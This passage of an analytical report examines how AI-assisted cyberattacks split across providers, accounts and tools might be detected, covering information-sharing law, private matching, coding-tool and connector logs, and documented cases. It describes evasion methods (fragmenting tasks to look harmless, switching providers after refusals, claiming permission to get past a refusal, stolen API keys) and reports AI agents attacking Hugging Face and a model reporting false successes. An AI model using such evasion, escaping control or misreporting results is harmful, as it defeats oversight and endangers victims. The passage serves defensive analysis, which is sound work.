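A customer who uses a model to rob a company doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. If the customer used a jailbreak, members could share it, but the attacker in the six-step operation may not need one because the fragments look harmless. The agreement lets members use what they receive to improve misuse detection, so the difficulty is the limit on what they may send. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies, also describes the agreement as narrow, with a focus on national security and public safety.

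Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged jailbreak collections and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They have also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts. The Forum says this has improved members' safety and security, but its reports don't give the number of exchanges, how long they took, or any case in which a warning stopped an attack. The Forum plans to include other AI companies and is exploring exchanges with governments.

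Companies also notify each other directly. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but doesn't say what the partners did with it. The report is also meant to help other developers recognise similar activity. For instance, its account of a Russian espionage group refers to a Microsoft report from July on the same method of delivering malware. Any company can compare its own findings with public reports like these, but often only long after the activity.

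Real operations can move much faster. Anthropic describes one breach that went from first access to bulk data theft in hours, and another in which the attacker collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. To interrupt these attacks, a warning from another provider would have had to arrive the same day in the first case and not much later in the second.

Some kinds of information also go out of date before others.

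| Information | What another provider could do with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network addresses | Find accounts that connected from them | Many people can share an address, and attackers can change theirs |
| File hashes, short fingerprints computed from files | Recognise a file that a user submits | Even a small change to the file produces a different hash |
| Account details, such as email addresses | Find the same person's accounts | Attackers can use new or stolen details |
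| Behaviour patterns, such as repeated instructions | Search for accounts that work in a similar way | Honest customers may match, so someone has to investigate |

The Russian group's AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, so the hash of one version wouldn't identify the next. The group's choice of targets and general way of working probably changed more slowly.

Companies in older industries, such as banking and energy, exchange warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, which usually serve one sector each. Meserole recommends adding information about AI to existing channels because trust between members takes time to build. He also says that many AI developers have voluntary channels with the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A sector's centre might help in the six-step operation by connecting what Provider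 A knows about the research with what the victim knows about the break-in.

The newest American government channel deals mainly with flaws in software. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reported in July 2026 that the group would bring AI developers together with companies that run essential services. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse under the same presidential order, which checks reports of flaws that AI models have found and passes them to those who can fix them. This could remove some ways into a victim's network, but Provider B wouldn't learn from it what a customer had done at Provider A.

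### Legal and commercial obstacles

A warning that names an account usually contains personal data. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation requires a lawful basis for sharing it. The regulation recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but the sharing must be necessary and proportionate. That is easier to argue for one attacker's email address than for thousands of customers' conversations. In the US, the Stored Communications Act limits when some online services may disclose the contents of customers' communications. Its exceptions include customers' consent and the protection of the service itself. How the act applies to conversations with AI models is unsettled.

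The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of the risk. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) explains that the act protects companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share threat information, and exempts that information from disclosure requirements. The act also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. But it predates generative AI and doesn't specifically address it. Unlike the address of a server that delivers malware, a month of harmless-looking prompts is not a familiar kind of threat information, so a provider's lawyers might hesitate to rely on the act to share those prompts.

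The protections have also lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, and they will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed a bill that would extend them through 2035. The chairman of the responsible Senate committee wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

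It is hard to tell how much this uncertainty reduces sharing. According to Bureaucracy Times, Michael Daniel, who heads a group of security companies called the Cyber Threat Alliance, hasn't seen much change without a long-term extension. Thirty-five business associations argue that fast sharing depends on the law. Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, named uncertainty about liability as a main reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. Security companies have established exchanges, so a lapse in the law may affect them less than it affects AI companies that are still working out what they can send.

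Model providers are also competitors. A warning about one attacker is unlikely to harm competition, but regular exchanges of customer lists could, and an agreement to reject the same customers might look like a boycott. The Forum has set up procedures to comply with antitrust law, but Meserole still asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control rules.

Companies also have reason to be cautious about sharing detailed warnings because these can reveal trade secrets, such as how the sender's monitors work or what its models can do. When the White House asked large technology companies about AI and information sharing in May 2026, some hesitated to provide sensitive information, according to TechTarget's *Security worries and warnings as AI use expands*. The Frontier Model Forum says companies will also share less if taking part exposes them to new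 reporting duties.

The main risk to customers is being falsely accused. Suppose Provider A sends two other companies a list of 1,000 accounts, of which 950 belong to attackers. If both companies ban everyone on the list, 50 innocent people could lose access to three services and have to appeal to each. Provider A might then treat the other companies' bans as confirmation of its suspicion, although they were based on the same evidence. A safer rule would let a warning trigger a review but not a ban, and would require the sender to pass on any correction.

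### Matching records privately

Companies could reduce the privacy problem by revealing only the entries that their records have in common. Private set intersection is a family of methods for doing this. One version works as follows:

1. Both providers use the same public function to turn each identifier, such as an email address, into a number h.
2. Provider A raises its numbers to a secret power a, and Provider B raises its own to a secret power b. They exchange the results.
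3. Each provider raises the numbers it received to its own secret power.
4. They compare the final numbers. An identifier on both lists produces the same result, because (hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ.

The method uses arithmetic in which working backwards to the secret power is impractical. Exchanging ordinary hashes would be less private, because Provider B could hash a long list of known email addresses and see which ones appeared on Provider A's list.

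Private matching works only if the attacker leaves the same identifier, such as a payment card, with both companies. In the six-step operation, the victim's web domain might be more useful, because it could appear both in the research done with Provider A's model and in the lookup of the target's systems done with Provider B's. But thousands of honest customers might mention a famous company's domain, so the providers would probably have to compare only accounts that already looked suspicious, and would again miss many harmless-looking fragments.

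For accounts that match, a related technique called secure multi-party computation could count the components that both providers hold and reveal only whether the total reaches four. The mathematics is well established, but the Forum's public updates don't mention using either technique. The count's accuracy would depend on the providers marking components the same way, and they would still need people to investigate the matches and permission to process personal data.

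### Duties to report misuse

Reporting laws mostly cover victims of attacks or severe incidents, which leaves providers to decide whether to report much ordinary misuse. A pending US rule would require many companies in 16 critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. The duty falls on the company that suffers the incident, so Provider A wouldn't have to report a customer who used its model to attack someone else. The rule is likely to take effect in early 2027.

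The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and a 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. Both laws define these incidents mainly in terms of severe harm. An attack that disrupted a power grid might qualify under the EU law, but many data thefts probably wouldn't, and a fragment of an attack with no known victim almost certainly wouldn't. In November 2026, CNA reported that US officials were still working on national standards for AI developers' incident reports.

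These reports go to authorities, usually after the harm has occurred. Provider A's report would help Provider B during an operation only if an authority received it early enough and was allowed to pass on the relevant details.

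## What coding-tool vendors, connector operators and network defenders can detect

Some companies already have, in one place, records that model providers could assemble only by sharing data. A coding-tool vendor may handle one person's work with several companies' models. Connector operators receive calls to outside tools, and the victim's systems may record the attack.

### Coding-tool vendors

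Isak and Dressman reached nine models through GitHub Copilot. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could each see only the work their own models did, while GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that runs Copilot, handled all of it.

The experiment didn't test how much this wider view helps, because each simulated attack stayed within one family of models. But results varied widely between models. One produced the login page for the phishing kit in 82% of its runs, and two never did. Isak and Dressman expect attackers to succeed more often if they can choose a different model for each part, so they recommend monitoring the user across all providers.

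A coding-tool vendor could do this without the private matching that separate providers would need. In the earlier example, an attacker obtained two of an attack's six components from each of three providers, and no provider raised an alert. If all the requests had gone through one Copilot account, GitHub could have kept a single list of all six.

GitHub says its filters detect and block harmful or offensive content in Copilot's prompts and answers, whichever company developed the model. It doesn't say whether the filters cover cyberattacks or compare one session with another. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) lists safety and security among the purposes for which it uses data, but this broad permission doesn't describe a monitoring system.

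What GitHub can see matters more because the model providers keep so little of Copilot's traffic. GitHub has zero data retention (ZDR) agreements with OpenAI and, for most features, with Anthropic. The main exceptions GitHub (2026) lists are Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, whose prompts and answers Anthropic keeps by default. If a user starts a project with Claude Opus and finishes it with Fable, Anthropic may keep only the second half. GitHub may not have the first half either, since Microsoft says retention for Copilot's business customers depends on how and where they use it.

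Copilot also offers Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model that GitHub warns may be less aligned than the others and more likely to produce harmful content. GitHub and Microsoft host it and send nothing to its developer, Moonshot AI, so they are the only companies that can monitor its use through Copilot.

Cursor, another coding tool, describes its monitoring in similarly general terms. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that model providers, including Cursor, may run risk classifiers and store flagged conversations for investigation. ConductAtlas' *Fraud and Abuse Prevention Usage* quotes Cursor's privacy policy as of 1 October 2026, which allowed Cursor to use personal data to detect and investigate abuse. Neither statement reveals how often Cursor looks for cyberattacks.

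For Claude models, Cursor seems to leave much of that work to Anthropic. Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* says that the blocks users see come from Anthropic's API, and Cursor's enterprise customers can now apply to Anthropic for looser safeguards. Requests to the approved models lose zero data retention (ZDR). If the same conversation also uses other models, requests to those keep ZDR, and only Cursor handles the whole conversation.

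Cursor also handles requests made with users' own API keys, because its servers assemble the final prompt. A user with separate accounts at three providers may therefore send requests to all of them through one Cursor account. An attacker could also open several Cursor accounts, and Cursor would then need to link them as a provider would, using evidence such as payment details or device data.

A provider that makes its own coding tool has both the provider's and the vendor's records, though usually only for its own models. It may also treat its API and its coding tool differently. OpenAI, for example, warns customers that the cyber safeguards in its API differ from those in Codex, its coding tool.

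### What employers can record

Coding-tool vendors also let business customers monitor their own staff. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* recommends hooks, which are programs that run at set points in an agent's work. For example, when the agent proposes a command, a hook can check it against the company's rules, block it if necessary and record it. The company can also set Cursor to block the action if the hook fails.

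Without hooks, an employer may have far fewer records to investigate. Cursor's audit logs cover logins and administrators' changes, so the company recommends using hooks to record development activity. For Grok Bot, an agent that can work on computers Cursor hosts, action recording is available only to enterprise customers and is off by default. Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* says companies can also use their existing data-loss software to inspect what employees send to Cursor.

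These controls could expose an employee who misuses a company account, or an outsider who takes one over. They do little against an attacker who buys a personal subscription and can approve every connector and tool call that requires approval in Cursor.

### Connector operators, registries and gateways

The operator of a remote connector can record each call, its inputs and the work the connector does in response. It normally receives none of the conversation that led to the call.

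Suppose a connector looks up companies' internet-facing systems. The operator can learn little from one lookup, but an account that looks up 400 unrelated companies in an hour may be searching for targets. The operator could notice this pattern even if the calls came from three providers' models, or from a program that used no model. A firm that rates companies' security might produce the same pattern, so the operator would still need to ask what the customer does.

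A connector operator can easily link a user's calls if the connector requires a login. Otherwise, the operator may have only a network address and the name of the calling program, which the caller can change. If a model provider's servers make the call, the network address is the provider's rather than the user's.

A public registry is a catalogue of connectors. Its operator can check who published a connector, scan the code and remove a dangerous entry. But calls go from the user's program to the connector without passing through the registry, so the operator has no record of how people use the connector.

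Checks on connectors also mostly protect honest users from malicious connectors. The security company Adversa AI, for example, recommends a checklist in which developers verify a connector's publisher, examine its permissions and require approval for destructive actions. These steps don't stop a malicious user from choosing a legitimate connector.

A company gateway is a server that routes all the tool calls made by the company's agents. It can record the calls, block tools that aren't on an approved list and hold risky actions until a person approves them. The company has to add these controls itself, because the protocol doesn't enforce them.

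Official guidance has begun to address this gap. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) says that secure defaults depend on careful implementation and testing. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists weak access controls and limited audit logging among the problems the agency identified. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) reports data leaks and several critical flaws in MCP deployments. The agency and coalition documents aim to protect organisations that use agents, but better logs would also help investigators trace an attack.

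Some monitoring products judge one tool call at a time, and others look at sequences of calls. Adversa AI describes the two kinds as complementary. A sequence monitor has a better chance of detecting an attack split into fragments, but the research results are modest. One FragBench test implied a false positive rate of about 5% per event. At that rate, a company whose agents produced 200,000 harmless events a day would get about 10,000 false alarms daily.

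A gateway can avoid some of these errors because the company knows what each agent is for. If a payroll agent doesn't need to list the machines on the network, the gateway can block it from doing so. A model provider, which serves thousands of organisations, usually can't apply such a narrow rule.

### Hosts, registrars and package registries

An attacker who splits the work across several AI tools still has to reach the victim. This often requires rented servers, domain names or software that victims will install, and each can leave records with companies that don't see the attacker's prompts.

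| Party | What it can record | Possible sign of an attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | The customer's account, connections from its servers | A new server contacts many unrelated organisations | Security research |
| Domain registrar | The buyer's details, the internet name and when someone registered it | The name imitates a bank or ministry | The real organisation registered it first to protect itself |
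| Package registry, which distributes software components | The uploader's account and the code | A new package reads saved passwords | A password manager |
| Website or online service | Logins, requests and account changes | One account appears in distant cities within minutes | A privacy service or a shared account |

Anthropic describes several operations that would have left such traces. In one, the Russian espionage group automated the registration of domain names and the setup of servers for phishing emails. A registrar would still have processed each registration, and a hosting company would have supplied the servers, whichever model planned the work.

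Another criminal used ten rented Amazon servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. Amazon and the app stores could in principle have noticed downloading on this scale, but researchers also download apps in bulk, so the volume alone wouldn't have proved a crime.

A hosting company may also see a campaign when each victim sees only the attack on its own systems. One group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days from the same infrastructure. A company hosting the servers could have seen connections to many of the targets, but encryption would usually hide what those connections carried, and an attacker can spread servers among several hosts.

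A package registry has the advantage of receiving the finished software, even if the attacker wrote the parts with different models. But a complete program can still be hard to judge. Isak and Dressman cite MOSAIC-Bench, a test in which coding agents introduced a security flaw through a series of harmless-looking tasks. AI reviewers saw the resulting code changes and still approved about a quarter of them.

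### The victim's security team

Victims can look for changes that nobody in their organisation approved. In the cases Anthropic describes, the Russian group registered its own devices in victims' accounts. It also changed the address records of at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which sent guests' traffic to its servers. A political hacker created administrator accounts on at least four websites. The victims could have found these changes by comparing their registered devices, address records and administrators with an approved list.

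Malware's behaviour may change less than its code when attackers keep rebuilding it, as the Russian group did. For instance, some of the group's programs blocked security updates on victims' computers, and a security company could notice that a machine had stopped requesting them. But attackers can also test new versions against behavioural detection, and Anthropic warns that a capable group could in theory adapt faster than defenders.

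Logins are another source of evidence. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, gives the example of one account used from New York, London and San Francisco within five minutes. It argues that website operators should check whether the activity is authentic, not just whether it is automated. This is sensible now that honest customers also use agents.

Unusual speed is only a weak clue here too, but it limits the time defenders have to respond. In the breach where bulk theft began within hours, an alert the next morning might only have helped reconstruct the attack.

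The evidence may also be outside the victim's network. The Russian group exported whole mailboxes from cloud email services. Data can go straight from such a service to the attacker, so monitoring tools on the victim's network may record nothing. In that case, the security team needs the cloud service's logs.

### Records of execution

An execution record is a computer's log of an event, such as a program starting, a user logging in or a file changing. It is evidence that an action took place, whereas a prompt shows only that someone asked for something.

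Consider the earlier request to scan a company's web server. Different records of it support different conclusions:

- The prompt shows that a user asked for a scan.
- The model's tool call shows that the model tried to start one.
- The tool's result shows what the user's program reported back.
- The server's log shows that the scan arrived, when it arrived and from which address.

The server's log is the strongest of these because the attacker doesn't initially control the server. An intruder who gains administrator rights may be able to delete the log, so many organisations copy their logs to a separate system.

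The victim can also check what a provider usually can't, such as whether a penetration tester's contract was still valid on the day of the scan.

Execution records rarely show whether a model wrote a command, and a login with a stolen password can look like the employee's own. These records also come later than much of a provider's evidence, because an attacker may do the research and write the tools weeks before the victim's systems record anything.

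### Attackers who use their own software

Checks by coding-tool vendors, registries and gateways mainly affect people who use commercial services. An attacker can write a program that calls a model API directly, connect it to private tools and keep no logs. One group that Anthropic investigated used a tool server to give its agents access to a software-analysis program, which they called thousands of times. Another used an open-source testing platform with its own local model gateway. If such software runs on the attacker's machines, no coding-tool vendor or outside connector operator has a record of its calls. The model provider still sees the calls its model makes, but if the model is also private, no outsider sees them.

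Even capable attackers sometimes use commercial coding tools. The Russian group ran some of its automated work through instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Monitoring these tools can therefore catch serious attackers, although some would probably switch to their own software if they were caught often.

The table applies this to the six-step operation, assuming the coding tool's traffic passes through its vendor's servers, the connector is remote and the attacker enters the network from a rented server.

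| Step | Model provider | Coding-tool vendor | Connector operator | Hosting company | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research on the target | Provider A | No | No | No | Only visits to its own website |
| 2. Tool-writing | Provider B | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3. Lookup of the target's systems | Provider B, the call and its result | The call and its result | Yes | No | Only if the connector contacts its systems |
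| 4. Entry | No | No | No | Connections from the server | Yes, if its logs cover the systems involved |
| 5. Movement inside the network | No | No | No | Perhaps connections that control the intrusion | Yes, with the same condition |
| 6. Sorting of the copied files | Provider A | No | No | No | No, though it may have logged the copying |

If the attacker replaced the coding tool and the connector with private software, the vendor and the connector operator would see nothing. Provider B would still receive the text of step 2 and its model's part in step 3, and steps 4 and 5 would leave the same traces. The victim's team could give the hosting company the address the intruder connected from. The hosting company might be able to identify the customer who rented the server, but it would have no record of which models the customer used.

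## How documented operations were caught

Model providers and security companies have published reports on real operations that used AI. These reports usually describe the attackers' work at length but often leave out what first drew attention to it. They also measure time differently. "Three weeks" may mean how long an attacker used one account rather than how long the provider took to notice.

### Sustained activity exposed GTG-1002

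Anthropic labels each group it tracks with "GTG" (Generative Threat Group) and a number. In mid-September 2025, it detected an operation by GTG-1002, which it says is a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic says the operation targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

The attackers divided the work inside one provider's service. Their own software held the overall plan, gave small tasks to separate Claude agents in Claude Code, and combined the results across sessions. The agents used tools through MCP. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the agent doing it didn't have the rest of the plan.

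People approved the main decisions, such as whether to move from researching a target to breaking in, but Anthropic estimates that they did 10% to 20% of the work. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. A monitor that checks messages for a stated purpose would have had few human messages to check.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. This fits the research in which monitors found more attacks when they used an account's history. But Anthropic doesn't say whether software or an employee noticed the activity, or how long the accounts had been active by then. MITRE dates the campaign to September 2025, which would mean Anthropic noticed within about two weeks. However, MITRE's entry closely follows Anthropic's account and may just repeat the month of detection.

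Anthropic confirmed that the attackers had carried out a handful of successful intrusions before they were caught, collecting login details and internal data. It also found signs that they had handed their access to other teams, and banning the accounts wouldn't have removed those teams from the victims' networks. However, Claude reported some false successes, such as obtaining login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

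Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers afterwards. It also began prototyping early detection of autonomous attacks and developing new techniques for investigating large distributed operations. This suggests its earlier systems weren't designed for this kind of attack.

#### The missing indicators

FMISec's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* reported scepticism about the case. Anthropic's report contains no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses or file hashes, that other defenders can look for. Without them, a company that suspected it was a target couldn't search its own logs for signs of the attack, and independent researchers couldn't confirm the attack or who was behind it.

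Anthropic notified affected organisations and the authorities, so some victims may have received indicators privately. File hashes might not have helped much, because the group relied mainly on common open-source testing tools that legitimate security testers also use. The addresses of the attackers' servers would have been more useful.

Anthropic's next major report, from September 2026, partly answers the criticism. It has sections on indicators for several groups, including the addresses attackers connected from.

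### Espionage groups with no published signal

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, as the report's most extensive case. Anthropic considers its evidence on the group consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group researchers have linked to Russia.

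GTG-20006 used separate automated workflows to build malware, set up servers, send phishing emails and organise stolen data. Another workflow checked whether security products had detected the malware and, if so, had agents rebuild it. Scheduled jobs collected data from victims' cloud storage with nobody present. The people involved mostly edited the instruction files that controlled these workflows.

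The group did a great deal of damage before Anthropic stopped it:

- It targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.
- It took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office.
- It copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

In its written account, Anthropic doesn't say when the operation began or what signal exposed the group, so readers can't work out how long detection took. Anthropic mentions Microsoft's July 2026 report on the hotel Wi-Fi attacks, but doesn't say whether that report led it to the group's accounts or whether it had already found them. Anthropic may have good reason to withhold the signal, since publishing it would show the group what to change.

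Each new version of the malware was harder for victims' security products to recognise, but the group needed a model to make it, so every rebuild gave Anthropic more evidence. That evidence should have been useful, because a session about why a security product flagged a program is more suspicious than most programming. It is unknown whether it helped in practice.

The Chinese-speaking group GTG-10007 also divided its work into parallel streams, including intrusions, research on foreign governments and a search for flaws in security products. Anthropic identified two of its members as undergraduates. The group targeted about 50 organisations and copied students' personal data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency. It saved target lists and passwords between sessions, but Anthropic doesn't report whether these helped expose the group. Anthropic banned the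 group's accounts and added monitoring for related activity.

### Attacks on other people's keys

Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. The criminals used different tools and seemed to work separately, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and goals that they belonged to one operation.

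These attackers stole AI API keys during their intrusions and moved their own work onto them. They used one key for about three weeks, while they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity service and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation. Stolen keys hide attackers behind the owner's account. They can also be resold, and the owner pays for the computing.

The attackers used the key for three weeks. It is unclear from the account whether they stopped because Anthropic noticed the activity, the owner cancelled the key or they moved on, so three weeks may not be how long detection took. But neither company stopped this use of the key sooner.

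In the wider operation, one technology company lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records. A breach at a software provider exposed data from about 200 of its customers. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the criminals, added measures to keep them from returning, and contacted authorities, industry partners and victims.

GTG-50029, the political hacker who used stolen keys for a month, was even harder to separate from honest customers. The hacker used several keys, so each owner's account held only part of the campaign. Part of the hacker's software also checked findings from different AI models. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacker had gained internal access to at least 14.

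An attacker with stolen keys can also spread an operation over several providers without opening an account with any of them. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, stole keys for multiple providers from one AI vendor and then used stolen keys for further attacks. If an attacker alternated between such keys, each provider would see extra activity from the vendor, a customer it trusted. Only the vendor could compare the bills from all the providers and notice that each had increased.

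### The breach that outsiders found

The breach of Mexican government systems is the clearest public example of an intrusion that used two companies' models. According to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, the attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine government agencies. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the attackers took 195 million citizen records, or about 150 gigabytes.

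The attackers seem to have divided the work between tools partly in response to refusals. According to Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, when Claude stopped helping, they turned to ChatGPT for advice on moving deeper into the network and organising stolen login details. A refusal by one provider may therefore send the next part of an attack to another provider that doesn't know about the refusal.

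SC Media reports that Claude objected to requests about deleting logs, but that the attackers got past its safeguards by claiming to have permission. A monitor that recorded the objection could have taken it into account when assessing later requests.

Gambit Security, an Israeli company, found the operation. Expert Insights explains that the attackers' conversations with Claude were accessible online. Because of this carelessness, Gambit could read conversations that normally only the provider and the user can see. Defenders cannot rely on other attackers making the same mistake.

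Reports differ on how long the operation lasted and whether one person or a small group was responsible. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), published in February, describes about a month of activity that began in December. Expert Insights, writing after Gambit's fuller report in April, gives late December to mid-February, about seven weeks.

Anthropic and OpenAI both identified and banned the accounts involved, according to Financial Radars' *AI-Assisted Hackers Blamed for Massive Security Breach* (2026). The bans would count as a success for either company's monitoring only if they came before the company heard from Gambit. For Anthropic, that success would still have come late, and if it instead acted on Gambit's information, its monitoring missed an attack on nine agencies.

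The size of the theft is also disputed. SC Media reports that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the claims. The agencies' own logs would be the best evidence of what the attackers took.

The bans may not have ended the activity. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, discusses Gambit's findings together with intrusions from June 2026. It traced the attackers' servers partly through security certificates, which identify a server to its visitors, and linked certificates from April and June to the same server. Network defenders can use this kind of evidence to connect activity across months, regardless of which models the attackers used or what the providers have deleted.

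### What one provider learns about another's model

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) describes the main case behind this warning, which was a propaganda campaign and not an intrusion. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement tried to plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. The wider effort involved hundreds of workers, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run DeepSeek and Qwen models as well as ChatGPT.

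After ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, the user came back for help with status reports about it. OpenAI learned from these reports about work that had never passed through its service. An organisation that divides its work among many tools may still need to write up the results, and the provider that helps with that may learn more than the others.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two other propaganda campaigns. The operators of the first used ChatGPT to edit work reports that set out their goals and their plans for avoiding detection on social media. While investigating the second, OpenAI looked outside its own records and found that accounts linked to the campaign had quoted an X post within hours of accounts from another network quoting it. That other network was spreading false claims about ChatGPT. OpenAI banned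 the ChatGPT accounts behind both campaigns, neither of which had drawn much response from real people.

OpenAI's closest cybersecurity examples are older. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that people running Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation that they planned to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) appears to describe the same accounts. It says someone had reportedly used the email address behind one of them to send phishing messages. A victim or an email company could report such an address, and OpenAI could match it with its registration records.

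Axios also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had each caught the same actor. OpenAI recognised the overlap after Anthropic published its threat report. Publication therefore connected two parts of the actor's work, but only after both companies had acted.

#### Many accounts at one provider

OpenAI has also caught an operation spread over many accounts. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to improve Windows malware. According to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*, the developer used temporary email addresses and made small improvements in one-off sessions.

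A monitor that kept a separate history for each account would have had almost nothing to combine. But the sessions probably had a lot in common, because they involved versions of the same program, and a shared file is one of the stronger links in a graph like FragBench's. OpenAI banned the accounts as a cluster.

Providers can link far more accounts when the accounts do similar things. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic linked more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who exchanged nearly 3 million messages a day with Claude at their peak. Anthropic says they were collecting answers to train another model. That kind of collection is only useful on a large scale, whereas three accounts could be enough for an intrusion.

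Anthropic also accuses two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of silently forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude. If this is true, some people who avoided Anthropic's service were using it without knowing it, and Anthropic could see part of their work.

#### A criminal service with several models behind it

Google describes Xanthorox, an underground service that advertised a private, self-hosted AI for writing malware and phishing messages. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* quotes Google's conclusion that the service actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini. Google says the service also used open-source MCP servers.

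Xanthorox thus worked as an intermediary, so the providers might not have been able to tell its customers apart. Google usually responds by disabling bad actors' accounts and projects. This can affect all of a service's customers at once, which is more efficient than looking for them individually, but the service could move their requests to another company's model.

Google has an unusual advantage in these investigations because it runs Gemini and also owns Mandiant, which helps organisations after break-ins. It can compare what happened in some victims' networks with what users asked Gemini to do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from Mandiant's cases, Gemini and the group's own research. The latest edition also covers misuse of other companies' AI tools.

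### Nine days inside one company

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their cyber skills, so no malicious customer was involved. But the attack gives a rare set of dates for a case in which one company held all the records of the AI's work.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

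The agents had left a great deal of evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had no privacy agreement to respect and did not need to ask a rival for information, and nobody had to prove who owned the accounts.

The delay shows that complete records are not enough if nobody examines them for the right signs. It isn't a fair measure of how OpenAI monitors customers, since a company may use different systems to monitor its internal tests. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state is suing OpenAI over the attack, alleging that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times and missed warnings. If the allegations are true, OpenAI had reason to check its records before Hugging Face was attacked.

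### The cases side by side

| Operation | How the work was divided | What exposed it | How long it had run | Harm before then | Provider's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Tasks for separate Claude agents with MCP tools | Sustained activity, which Anthropic noticed | Perhaps two weeks or less | A handful of intrusions | Bans, better classifiers, work on early detection |
| GTG-20006 | Automated workflows for each function | Anthropic found it but doesn't name the signal | Not stated | Mail from at least eight organisations, 300,000 identity records | Disruption and stronger safeguards |
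| GTG-50014 | Several criminals, their own accounts and stolen keys | Anthropic found it but doesn't name the signal | About three weeks on one key | Theft from many companies and their customers | Bans, new detection measures, contact with victims |
| Mexican government breach | Claude Code and GPT-4.1 | Conversations left online, which Gambit found | About seven weeks of activity | 195 million records, by Gambit's count | Bans by Anthropic and OpenAI |
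| Campaign against Takaichi | ChatGPT and local models | OpenAI found it, and status reports revealed its extent | Unclear | Harassment and propaganda | Ban |
| Xanthorox | Several commercial models and MCP servers | An investigation by Google | Unclear | Unclear | Google disables such accounts and projects |
| Hugging Face attack | About 700 of OpenAI's own agents | Disclosure by the victim, then OpenAI's investigation | Nine days from the start to OpenAI's finding | A break-in at Hugging Face | Containment of the agents |

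None of the published explanations for these cases attributes detection to a classifier that recognised one bad request. The known clues were an account's persistence, the attackers' own records and a victim's report. This supports monitoring over longer periods and cooperating with outsiders, although providers have less reason to write about attacks that a classifier blocked.

### Three different delays

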